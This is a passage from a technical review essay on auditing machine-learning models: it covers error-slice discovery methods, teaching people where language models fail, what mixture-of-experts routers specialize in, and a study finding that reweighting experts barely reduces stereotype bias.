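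However, different descriptions can apply to the same weakness. *HiBug2* (2025) retrained a classifier on one slice, white teddy bears in a sitting pose, and the classifier's accuracy also rose on overlapping slices. The weakness may have been broader than any one description.

All the participants in the study were students with some training in machine learning, and they examined only one image classifier. Radiologists looking at X-rays might recognise features that these students could not, or disagree for other reasons. Participants also saw only 20 images per slice, and several wanted to see more of the classifier's results before settling on a description.

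### How a coherent slice can mislead

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the misleading slices come from how these methods search. A method that favours high error can pick the failures out of a group on which the model does well overall. In an extreme case that Plumb and colleagues had already described, a classifier correctly labels 90% of the photographs of zebras with people, but the slice contains only the other 10%, so the classifier's accuracy on the group appears to be zero.

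Suppose a classifier detects 800 of the giraffes in 1,000 photographs. The giraffe stands beside a zebra in 200 of these photographs and in the dark in another 50. An algorithm returns 20 photographs from each group.

| Group | Photographs | Missed | Accuracy on the group | Missed in the slice | Accuracy on the slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a zebra | 200 | 40 | 80% | 18 of 20 | 10% |
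| In the dark | 50 | 30 | 40% | 14 of 20 | 30% |

Both slices are perfectly coherent, since every photograph fits its slice's description. An engineer comparing them would worry more about zebras, although the classifier generally does as well on zebras as on giraffes. The real problem is dark photographs, on which accuracy is 40 points below average. The classifier would get about four of twenty randomly chosen photographs from the zebra group wrong.

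This problem differs from the chance patterns that appear when an auditor looks at many small groups, because more data makes it worse. A group of 2,000 zebra photographs would contain 400 errors for the algorithm to select from. Applying the slicing rule to fresh images may not help either. Domino uses each image's label and prediction to assign it to a slice, so new zebra photographs that the classifier misses tend to join the slice, while those it gets right go elsewhere. The slice keeps its high error rate on fresh data even though the description "giraffes beside zebras" is a poor guide to errors. The auditor therefore has to test the description on every image that fits it, including those the classifier got right.

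### Starting from the description

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) automates that test for text. Its tool, SemSlicer, turns a concept such as "Muslim" into a yes-or-no question. A large language model answers the question for eight examples, and a smaller model uses those answers to label the whole dataset. The labels do not depend on whether the tested classifier was right, so the method does not select for errors. It also finds texts that a keyword search would miss, such as a comment about Turkey that never uses the word "Muslim".

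The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 known groups in four datasets. The labels from its best fully automatic version had an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of only 71.6%. The tool still identified all seven groups on which the classifiers did significantly worse, with one false alarm. On comments about gay people in a hate-speech dataset, the classifier's true accuracy was 70.6%, close to the overall 69.4%, but its accuracy on the comments that SemSlicer selected for this group was 63.8%. Errors in selecting a group's examples can therefore make a classifier look weak on that group when it is not.

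Labelling 6,000 comments for one concept cost about $1.70, against an estimated $432 for human workers. But someone still has to think of the concept. In a case study with one researcher, the concept "gender" returned many texts that merely contained gendered pronouns. After the researcher realised that the relevant concept was a power imbalance, the tool produced more useful groups. *VISLIX* (2025) supports similar trial and error for images by letting experts enter a description and inspect the images that match it.

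*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has language models propose the descriptions as well. A model that processes both images and text then scores how well each detected or missed object fits a description, and the method keeps descriptions for which errors become more common as the fit improves. On a new benchmark of object detection failures, its precision at ten was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. However, the test uses the steepest rise found across many small windows of data, some of which may contain only five objects, so a steep rise can easily occur by chance.

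An auditor who tests many descriptions still runs this risk, even if each description was stated in advance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses it with a procedure called JANUS. For a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, JANUS compares the model's error rates with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the examples to see how large a difference chance can produce. To pass, a property must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out examples.

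The researchers applied JANUS to the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, gave to 115 questions about long documents. In one analysis, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of at least ten points on the first half of the data. Only one stood out from the shuffled versions, and its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 on the second half. A separate search algorithm found groups of these questions with error rates of 85% to 93%, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties.

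The real patterns may have been too weak to detect. In simulations with samples of similar size, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It did confirm six properties in an artificial task that required looking up codes in tables, but five of them involved the same difficulty, a long chain of lookups. The number of confirmed properties can therefore be larger than the number of underlying causes.

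### Asking people which examples belong

Active slice discovery uses human judgment earlier, while the group is still being defined. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few examples that a person has labelled as inside or outside a slice. An algorithm learns from these labels, picks another example for the person to label, and repeats the process. The person's labels thus define the group, and the algorithm extends them to the rest of the data.

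The experiments used online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, with existing labels in place of the human judge. The algorithm received either the internal representations of the open language model Llama 3.1 8B or the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses such representations as a small number of active features. Choosing the comments the algorithm was least certain about worked better than choosing at random or for variety.

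A few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians accurately. Slices defined by readers' reactions were harder to recognise. With some of the inputs, accuracy on "disagree" and "sad" improved little even with nearly 1,000 labels. Comments about a religion share vocabulary, while people can disagree with comments on any subject.

The best result for "disagree" was 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels, 2% of those available. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels using the autoencoder's features, and 81.0% with 3,500 labels using the raw representations. These are the highest scores each version achieved on the test data, so they are somewhat optimistic. The study also gives no figure for how common the slice was. If only 15% of comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate.

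These experiments tested whether an algorithm can learn a group that someone has already defined, not whether a language model makes more errors on that group or whether people agree on its boundaries. Since participants in the 2023 study often saw different groups in the same images, two human judges could lead the algorithm to learn different slices.

### Teaching people a language model's errors

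A description of a slice has to be useful to its reader as well as correct. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) presented IntegrAI, which finds regions of data where people should or should not rely on an AI system and teaches them the difference. A language model describes each region, then revises the description using examples from inside the region that the description seems to miss and examples from outside the region that it seems to fit. For a set of apple photographs, the full method produced "apple", while a version without examples from outside the region produced "fruit".

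The lessons made people more accurate at an image task, but not at answering multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) investigated three possible reasons for the second result: the errors might have no common patterns, the method might not find them, or the study might have measured the wrong outcome.

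Patterns did exist. The researchers grouped questions by school subject or mathematical skill and computed two figures for each group:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all errors}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{correct answers in the group}}$$

A group counted as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o had one such group, containing 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 had five, together containing 37.6%. Both models are several generations old, so current models may have quite different weak points.

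The threshold does not always identify a slice, because it ignores the model's overall error rate. On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, all five mathematics subjects met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and together contained all of its mathematics errors. A user would learn from this to avoid the model for mathematics, but not which kinds of mathematics were especially risky.

Methods for finding the patterns gave mixed results. The researchers compared each method's descriptions with the known groups, and another language model scored the best match for each group from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The table gives results from up to seven combinations of model and dataset.

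| Method | Material used to find patterns | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Wrong answers | 3.6 | 2.9–4.5 |
| Mapper graphs | Clusters containing errors | 3.2 | 1.7–4.5 |
| D5 | Wrong and correct answers | 3.0 | 2.4–3.4 |
| IntegrAI | Clusters, with counterexamples | 2.9 | 2.4–3.1 |

Simply asking GPT-4o what the wrong answers had in common worked best on average. This is surprising because the wrong answers alone don't show whether the model also gets many similar questions right. But the score used here, like the one in Domino's benchmark, counts only the best match for each known group, so a method could score well while also producing many false descriptions.

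People did benefit from the lessons when the researchers measured a different outcome. In the earlier study, someone might have recognised that the AI was unreliable but still not known the right answer. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 participants whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, before and after teaching them IntegrAI's descriptions. Eighteen became better at predicting the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). No control group answered the questions twice without the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from repetition. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited after a pilot with online workers produced many unusable answers.

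The effect varied widely by subject. Participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics. It fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. In the subjects where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the questions.

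## What the experts in large language models divide up

A language model with experts already partitions its tokens, because its router assigns each one to experts. An auditor who knew what each expert handles could use those groups without clustering or training a second model. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about what the experts handle, partly because they have measured different things.

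### Topic, syntax and meaning

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts that specialized in particular subjects. Each of Mixtral's 32 layers has eight experts, two of which process each token. The researchers counted how often the router chose each expert on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text. In the first, middle and last layers, the counts were very similar for scientific papers from ArXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The one exception was a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, for which the counts differed slightly.

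The routing showed signs of following syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert each time it appeared, and so did the spaces that indent code. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

Mixtral turned out to be unusual. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced the model of that name, reports many experts that the router used far more or far less often than chance on particular kinds of text. It describes one expert in the first layer as nearly 100% specialized on ArXiv papers. The paper suggests that Mixtral's experts are alike because its developers built them from an existing network, Mistral. Even in OLMoE, however, the link between expert and domain is weak. In the measurements by Hou and Yurtsever described earlier, the mutual information between them was only 7%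 of its maximum.

Grammar seemed a better candidate for what the experts divide up, but the routing might simply reflect which word each token is. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, recorded which experts each token of 5,000 English sentences passed through in six models. A small classifier given only this record identified the token's part of speech 75% to 89% of the time. Always guessing a word's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, so knowing the word alone would be enough to reach the classifier's accuracy.

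To separate a word from its meaning, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They asked six models to define the word in each sentence and counted the experts that the two uses had in common. If a layer has *N* experts, *k* of which are active, and two uses share *o* of them, the score is

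$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

The term *k*²/*N* is the overlap expected by chance. DeepSeek-R1 activates 8 of 256 experts, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.25 experts, and sharing four experts gives a score of 0.48.

In all six models, the overlap was higher when the word had the same meaning in both sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. It was also higher when the researchers replaced "glorious" with "splendid" than with "notable". The average differences were only a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means identical experts. Meaning therefore has a small effect on routing, and some of that effect may come from the rest of the sentence, since two sentences that use a word in the same sense are often about similar things.

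A single example can look much more dramatic. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that in a model with 1,024 experts per layer, 86% of the experts that processed the word "bank" differed between a passage about a river and one about finance. To interpret that figure, we also need to know how much the experts overlap between two passages about rivers. Olson and colleagues made this kind of comparison.

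### Superposed specialization

Lasy and colleagues point out that text contains many more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They propose that an expert handles a collection of narrow features that have little to do with one another, which they call superposed specialization. If experts specialized by domain instead, the topics that share an expert should be related, as anatomy and diseases are.

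To find these features, they used sparse autoencoders, like the one in the experiments on active slice discovery. Such a network converts a token's internal representation *x* into a much longer list *z*, keeps only the *s* largest entries, and tries to rebuild *x* from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c,\; s\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* and *c* to bring the reconstruction close to the original. For OLMoE, the list has 32,768 entries, and 32 of them are active for each token. Because so few entries can be active at once, each tends to stand for something recognisable, such as the names of spices.

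The researchers then estimated how much removing each feature would change the router's choice of a given expert, and took the 20 features with the largest effect. A language model described each feature in words, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If they were a random selection, they would on average fall into

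$$50 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters. The average was 11.3 for a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 for the last layer of OLMoE. One expert responded to both C++ preprocessor directives and spices and herbs.

This is good evidence against experts with a single narrow topic, but it doesn't show that experts have no main topic. With 50 clusters, a broad domain such as medicine could easily cover several. An expert with ten related features and ten unrelated ones would occupy 11 clusters, even though half its features shared a theme. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, which could split up sets of related features that several experts share.

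The features also produced better explanations of routing. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model examples in which one of an expert's 45 most important features was active, separated by whether the router had chosen the expert, and asked it for a single description. Another model used the description to predict which of 100 passages contained tokens routed to the expert, as 15 of them did. On gpt-oss-20b, the average F1 score was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of the tokens the expert handled most often and 0.26 for always answering yes. On OLMoE it was 0.60, compared with 0.34 for the token list. The explanations are still rough, since fewer than half of the passages that matched a description on gpt-oss-20b had tokens routed to the expert.

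### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. One is interference. An expert that handles two features at the same time has to keep their computations separate, which is difficult if both use the same neurons. Features that rarely occur together, such as code and cooking, can share neurons with little interference, whereas related features often occur together and interfere with each other.

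The other reason is load balancing. Qiu and colleagues found that balancing over only a few texts at a time spreads each domain's tokens over all the experts.

*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect in small models trained on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Each layer had 32 experts and used four per token, so every language could have four experts of its own. The researchers measured purity, the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts and counting only tokens that clearly belonged to one language. When training balanced expert use within each text, higher purity always meant less even use. When training balanced it across many texts, the models could combine high purity with even use. The pattern also held in a model 35 times as large.

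These experiments confirm that narrow balancing can split a domain among experts, but they don't show the other half of the hypothesis, that the fragments in each expert are unrelated. They also suggest that a purely domain-based division would work poorly anyway. Models that sent every token to the experts for its language made worse predictions than models that learned all their routing. The best version fixed the routing for only about half the tokens and let digits, punctuation and other general-purpose tokens go to any expert.

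### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialization is a property of the model's internal representations and that the router merely passes it on. If *h* is a token's representation and *P* is the router's matrix of weights, then for any two tokens *i* and *j*,

$$\|P h_i - P h_j\| \;\le\; \|P\| \, \|h_i - h_j\|$$

where ‖*P*‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If two tokens have nearly the same representation, their scores must be nearly the same too. The researchers prove a tighter version that uses only the directions in which the representations vary most, and they check the relationship in five models. Texts from different domains use different experts, on this account, because the model represents them differently.

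Tokens with different representations can go to the same experts. Mixtral's router turns the 4,096 numbers in a token's representation into eight scores, so representations can differ along at least 4,088 independent directions without changing the choice of experts. The paper's abstract calls similar representations "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but its plots show many pairs of tokens with dissimilar representations and similar scores. Similar scores don't quite guarantee the same experts either, because a tiny change can determine which of two experts is chosen when their scores are almost tied.

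The argument establishes that routing contains no information about a token that its representation lacks. But the router's weights determine which differences between representations affect routing, and training shapes the router and the representations together. For example, if all the representations in a batch share a component, that component pushes every token towards the same experts, so a load-balancing loss trains the router to ignore it. The researchers prove this for a simplified loss and find signs of it in gpt-oss-20b. When the batch is a single legal document, the shared component may be what marks the text as legal.

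Three of their experiments show how hard it is to predict expert use from a text's subject. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics competition and recorded which experts three MoE models used on them. Two solutions to the same problem by different authors shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as two solutions to different problems by the same author. In these texts, the author's way of writing affected the routing about as much as the problem did.

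In another experiment, a chat model used nearly identical experts for both questions in a pair until it began its answer. The routing then diverged sharply for some pairs but not for others, and it was impossible to tell which from the questions. In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts even to read a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers barely affected the model's predictions on such prompts, but made them considerably worse once the text included an answer. The researchers suspect that late layers prepare the opening words of the reply, which are much the same for any prompt.

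### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that a few experts dominate every subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU test into nine domains and averaged the routing weight each expert received in each domain. In every layer, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in nearly all domains. In the layers the paper highlights, these "standing committees" had two to five members and received at least 29.7% of the total weight, the share of two experts in OLMoE. In a late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5%.

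In several domains, words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms were spread over many experts. The researchers conclude that the committee handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, while the other experts handle specialist knowledge.

The committee's share may depend heavily on where the researchers measured it. By default, they recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. If the prompts all end in similar words, that token will look much the same in physics and in law. The late-layer results for gpt-oss-20b fit this explanation, since a model at the end of a multiple-choice question is about to produce the same kind of reply in every subject. The researchers also analysed ordinary web text, but most of their evidence comes from MMLU. The committee's membership also depends on the number of active experts.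 When the researchers reduced that number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original committee remained.

They also tested whether the committee matters by suppressing its members in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. The model clearly relies on these experts. But removing the experts with most of a layer's weight is a large disturbance whatever they do, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare it with removing other experts. We therefore can't infer the committee's function from this result.

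### Task experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*, arguing that an expert performs a narrow task that can be described in one sentence. An expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. Others complete chemical names, continue phrases after "and", or supply patent vocabulary.

To find these tasks, the researchers examined what each expert contributes rather than what the router sends it. They multiplied the size of the expert's output by its routing weight, selected the 20 passages with the largest products, and had a language model write a label describing them. They then tested whether another model could use the label to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

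They also tested the labels on new sentences. For an expert that completes idioms, a test sentence might be "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should be active at "the" and make "room" more likely. The test covered 30 randomly chosen experts in OLMoE. On sentences written to match its label, an expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not choose it in 80% of cases. Only the first result supports the labels, because OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts at a time and an arbitrary expert would therefore be absent 87.5% of the time.

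In another analysis, the researchers grouped the vocabulary into clusters and measured how far each expert's tokens departed from the layer's average. The tokens that experts favour in their output became much more distinctive in the late layers. The divergence was highest with 5,000 small clusters and lower with ten broad ones. They take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. But finer clusters tend to give a higher divergence anyway, because merging clusters can only hide differences. The increase in late layers is better evidence, because it comes from comparing layers with the same clusters.

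### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different tokens.

| Study | Tokens examined | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | All tokens in texts on a subject | How often the router chose each expert |
| Olson and colleagues | One word in two sentences | Experts that both uses shared |
| Lasy and colleagues | Tokens from varied texts | Features that predict the router's choice |
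| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Mainly the last token of a question | Average routing weight in each subject |
| Herbst and colleagues | Tokens on which the expert had most influence | Tasks that describe the expert's contribution |

Several of these findings are compatible. An expert can rank near the top in every subject because it handles common words, and still respond to a word's meaning elsewhere. The geometry account is compatible with all the others, since any pattern in the routing must also be present in the representations.

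The real disagreement is over whether one sentence can describe an expert. Lasy and colleagues used the method of Herbst and colleagues to produce labels, then tested them on a harder task of their own. The average F1 score was 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. The two tests differ in difficulty. With equal numbers of positive and negative passages, always answering yes gives an F1 score of 0.67.

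Simple arithmetic also supports Lasy and colleagues on this point. An average expert in OLMoE processes one token in eight. Closing brackets in LaTeX make up a tiny fraction of ordinary text, so an expert with an average load must mostly process other tokens. Its label may correctly describe where it has the most influence without describing most of the tokens the router sends it. An auditor who wants to use experts as groups needs a description of all those tokens.

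Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile experts that serve many subjects with routing that differs between subjects. They looked inside the experts at individual neurons. A neuron's importance for a domain is

$$I = \|w\| \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p_t\, a_t\big)^2}$$

where *p* is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert on token *t*, *a* is the neuron's activation, and ‖*w*‖ is the size of the neuron's effect on the output. In six models, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain had 58% to 74% of these neurons in common, while samples from different domains had 15% to 24%.

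Some of this agreement could arise just because both samples used the same experts. The researchers therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons but those neurons were chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so much of the division by domain happens within experts.

They then selected the neurons that were important for only one group of text. For a given group, between 13% and 23% of a layer's experts contained more than their share of these neurons, and the router sent those experts more of the group's tokens. The same experts also contained neurons that were important for other groups, so a count of tokens per expert would show a preference for a domain without a clear boundary, roughly as earlier studies had found.

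The format of a text mattered as well as its subject. A sample of multiple-choice tasks and a sample of text-generation tasks from the same category shared on average only 35% of their important neurons, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. This is another reason to be cautious about the standing committee, since every MMLU question has the same format.

### Choosing a unit for an audit

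Mixed experts make poor groups for finding errors. Suppose that dates make up 1% of a model's tokens and that the router sends every date to a single expert, which also handles enough other text to receive 12.5% of all tokens. The model gets 60% of the dates wrong and 10% of everything else. Dates make up 8% of the expert's tokens, so its error rate is

$$0.08 \times 0.60 + 0.92 \times 0.10 = 0.14$$

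The overall error rate is 10.5%. The router sends every date to one expert, but that expert's error rate is only slightly above average, and a person reading a sample of its tokens would find that about one in twelve is a date. If the auditor instead grouped tokens by a feature for dates, that group's error rate would be 60%.

Using features requires training an autoencoder for each layer, and the autoencoder may not represent the feature that matters. With 32,768 features, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 1,600 of them by chance, so the auditor would need to check the candidates on fresh data. The auditor would also rely more on the autoencoder's division of the data than on the router's.

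In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The router sent the same token through visibly different sequences of experts depending on whether the colon was part of a Python type annotation, introduced something or was part of a time of day.

To explain this, they split each representation into the part that can affect the router's scores and the part that cannot. The first part alone predicted the current layer's first-choice expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Each layer therefore seems to sort tokens by a different criterion. A sequence of these crude choices can be quite specific, much as a series of yes-or-no questions can identify an object.

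The researchers then grouped tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish that had the same first-choice expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents, and another contained brand names. In a separate test, they clustered tokens using only the visible part of the representation. Ten tokens from one of these clusters included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens, compared with 1.1 for clusters based only on the invisible part. Both kinds of cluster nearly always passed an automated interpretability check, so the check is weak evidence by itself. The variety of tokens better supports the claim that routing follows function more than spelling.

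Exact paths divide the data so finely that many groups would be too small for an auditor to calculate a reliable error rate. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, while the study used about 10 million tokens. Paths through only two layers would give 1,024 possible groups with nearly 10,000 tokens each on average, but the groups would probably be less coherent. Ye and colleagues judged the groups by meaning and didn't measure errors, so their results don't show which path length an auditor should choose.

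The auditor also has to decide whether to record routing for the prompt alone or for the answer as well. Experiments by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that routing recorded only on the prompt may make very different questions look alike, particularly in late layers. Including the answer captures differences that appear only during generation, but the groups may then partly reflect how the model phrased its answer.

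## Whether routing separates demographic groups and controls bias

Adding the word "female" to a sentence about a nurse changes which experts a language model uses to process it. If those experts produce the model's stereotypes about women, using them less should make the model less biased. But the router may be responding only to the word, while the stereotype arises elsewhere in the network.

Observing the routing can show that it detects a group, but only changing it can show whether it causes the group's failures.

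*Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* tests whether routing separates demographic groups and whether it controls bias, using a procedure called FARE (Fairness-Aware Routing Equilibrium). The researchers applied FARE to OLMoE, Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have between 7 and 47 billion parameters.

### How FARE finds and suppresses sensitive experts

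The researchers started from neutral prompts such as "The nurse said that" and inserted demographic words to get prompts such as "The female nurse said that". To score the experts, they used words for gender, race, religion and nationality. In each layer they counted how often the router chose expert *e* for tokens in neutral prompts (*n*), in prompts about a group (*g*), and in all prompts together. Two quantities measure an expert's sensitivity to a group:

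$$\mathrm{ARD} = \big|P(e \mid g) - P(e \mid n)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{P(e \mid g)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose the router chooses an expert for 10% of neutral tokens, 16% of tokens in prompts about women and 12% of all tokens. The activation rate difference (ARD) is 0.06 and the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 0.42. For a rarer expert with rates of 1%, 2% and 1.5%, the ARD is only 0.01 but the PMI is still 0.42, so PMI can identify experts that ARD would miss. The researchers average the absolute values over all groups, rescale each measure within the layer, and add them with weights of 1 and 0.3. Their formula also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but this is the same for every expert in a layer, so the rescaling removes it.

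Because the score ignores signs, an expert that the router avoids when a demographic word appears counts as sensitive too. FARE reduces the routing probability *p* of every sensitive expert:

$$p'(e) \propto p(e)\,\max\big(1 - \lambda\,\varphi(e),\; 0\big)$$

Here *φ* is the expert's score divided by the highest score in the layer, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *λ* is 2, an expert with *φ* = 0.25 has its probability halved before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and an expert with *φ* of 0.5 or more is excluded. The router then picks the top experts as usual. The same penalties apply to every token, whether or not the text mentions a demographic group.

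The researchers measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. Stereotype preference is the share of pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so a model with no preference would score 50%. They used 300 of these pairs to choose which layers to change and how strongly, while keeping perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, within a limit.

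### Changed routing, unchanged preference

Routing did respond to the demographic words. The median divergence between demographic and neutral prompts ranged from 0.013 in Mixtral to 0.090 in Qwen3, and it varied more between models than between gender, race, religion and nationality. Some of this divergence may be unrelated to demographics, because the inserted words made the prompts one or two tokens longer and one template had no neutral version. The study did not test an ordinary adjective, such as "tall", to measure how much any extra word changes the routing.

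Reweighting the experts hardly affected stereotype preference. DeepSeekMoE is missing from the table because no strength improved its score on the 300 pairs.

| Model | Layers changed | Tokens with a different expert set | Preference before | Preference after | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1 of 16 | 99.7% | 68.4% | 67.8% | −0.6 (−1.7 to 0.5) |
| Mixtral | 3 of 32 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 66.5% | −0.5 (−1.3 to 0.3) |
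| Qwen1.5 | 1 of 24 | 60.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | −1.3 (−2.2 to −0.3) |
| Qwen3 | 3 of 48 | 99.4% | 60.5% | 59.7% | −0.8 (−2.1 to 0.5) |

The change in Qwen1.5 has a p-value of 0.015, but the researchers ran 16 tests (four models on four benchmarks), and no change remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The share of tokens with a different expert set overstates the size of the intervention. In the layer that FARE changed in OLMoE, an average token kept roughly five of its eight experts, and only 4.9% of the routing probability moved away from the original experts. But stronger versions did not help. Raising *λ* to as high as 6 changed preference by at most 1.3 points in every model, although OLMoE's perplexity rose by up to 45%. Removing up to 30 of the most sensitive experts also changed preference by at most 1.3 points.

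Random scores worked about as well as the demographic ones. They lowered preference by 0.3 to 0.9 points in three models, and by 1.5 points in Qwen3, where FARE lowered it by 0.8. Inverting the scores in OLMoE had the only large effect, lowering preference by 6.1 points. But this removed 58 of the layer's 64 experts and raised perplexity by about 80%, so the model may simply have become worse at distinguishing sentences of any kind.

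The totals are small partly because individual pairs changed in opposite directions. In Qwen3, 54 pairs switched from the stereotypical sentence to the other one, while 42 switched the opposite way. This looks more like general disturbance than a reduction in bias. The researchers also had the four models write text under four sets of conditions and found no consistent change in toxicity, negative words or similarity to stereotypical answers.

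The CrowS-Pairs benchmark may be part of the difficulty. A prefix instruction to respond without bias raised stereotype preference in all five models, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. The researchers acknowledge that some of the benchmark's items have known validity problems.

The researchers also caution that the 300 pairs used for selection overlap with the evaluation data, so the evaluation is not independent and the intervals don't account for the selection. Such overlap usually exaggerates an effect, so it is unlikely to explain why this one was so small. A more serious problem is that the selection was unreliable. The measured preference on 300 pairs has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, and when the researchers drew the pairs three times, only two of the five models had any layer that was selected in all three draws. A better way of choosing layers might therefore find a larger effect.

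### Experts that respond to a group without controlling its errors

FARE's result may be due to other experts being able to largely substitute for the ones it replaced. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed active experts from OLMoE at individual tokens. Removing seven of the eight active experts raised perplexity by less than 9% on average in the early and middle layers, including the one FARE changed, but by 54% in the last layer. Replacing about three experts in a middle layer would therefore probably change little, although an average over ordinary text could hide an effect on stereotypes.

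Routing statistics also failed to show which experts mattered. In three models, Engmann and colleagues ranked the active experts by four measures, such as how often the router chose them across a body of text, then compared the effects of removing the highest- and lowest-ranked experts. None of the 60 combinations of measure and layer passed their statistical criteria. The router's weight for a given token did predict an expert's importance, but only in OLMoE's last layer, where the effect was 0.23 standard deviations. One of the rejected combinations had an effect of about 0.22, so the study doesn't rule out weak relationships. Still, FARE's scores also come from average routing frequencies, and these results give little reason to expect such averages to identify important experts.

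Experts can also matter for a group without being specific to it. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. For each of six kinds of text (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general questions), they chose the 16 most strongly associated experts and fixed these choices before testing. They counted a set as a module if disabling it hurt performance on its own kind of text more than disabling 16 random experts did, and hurt performance on every other kind at most a third as much.

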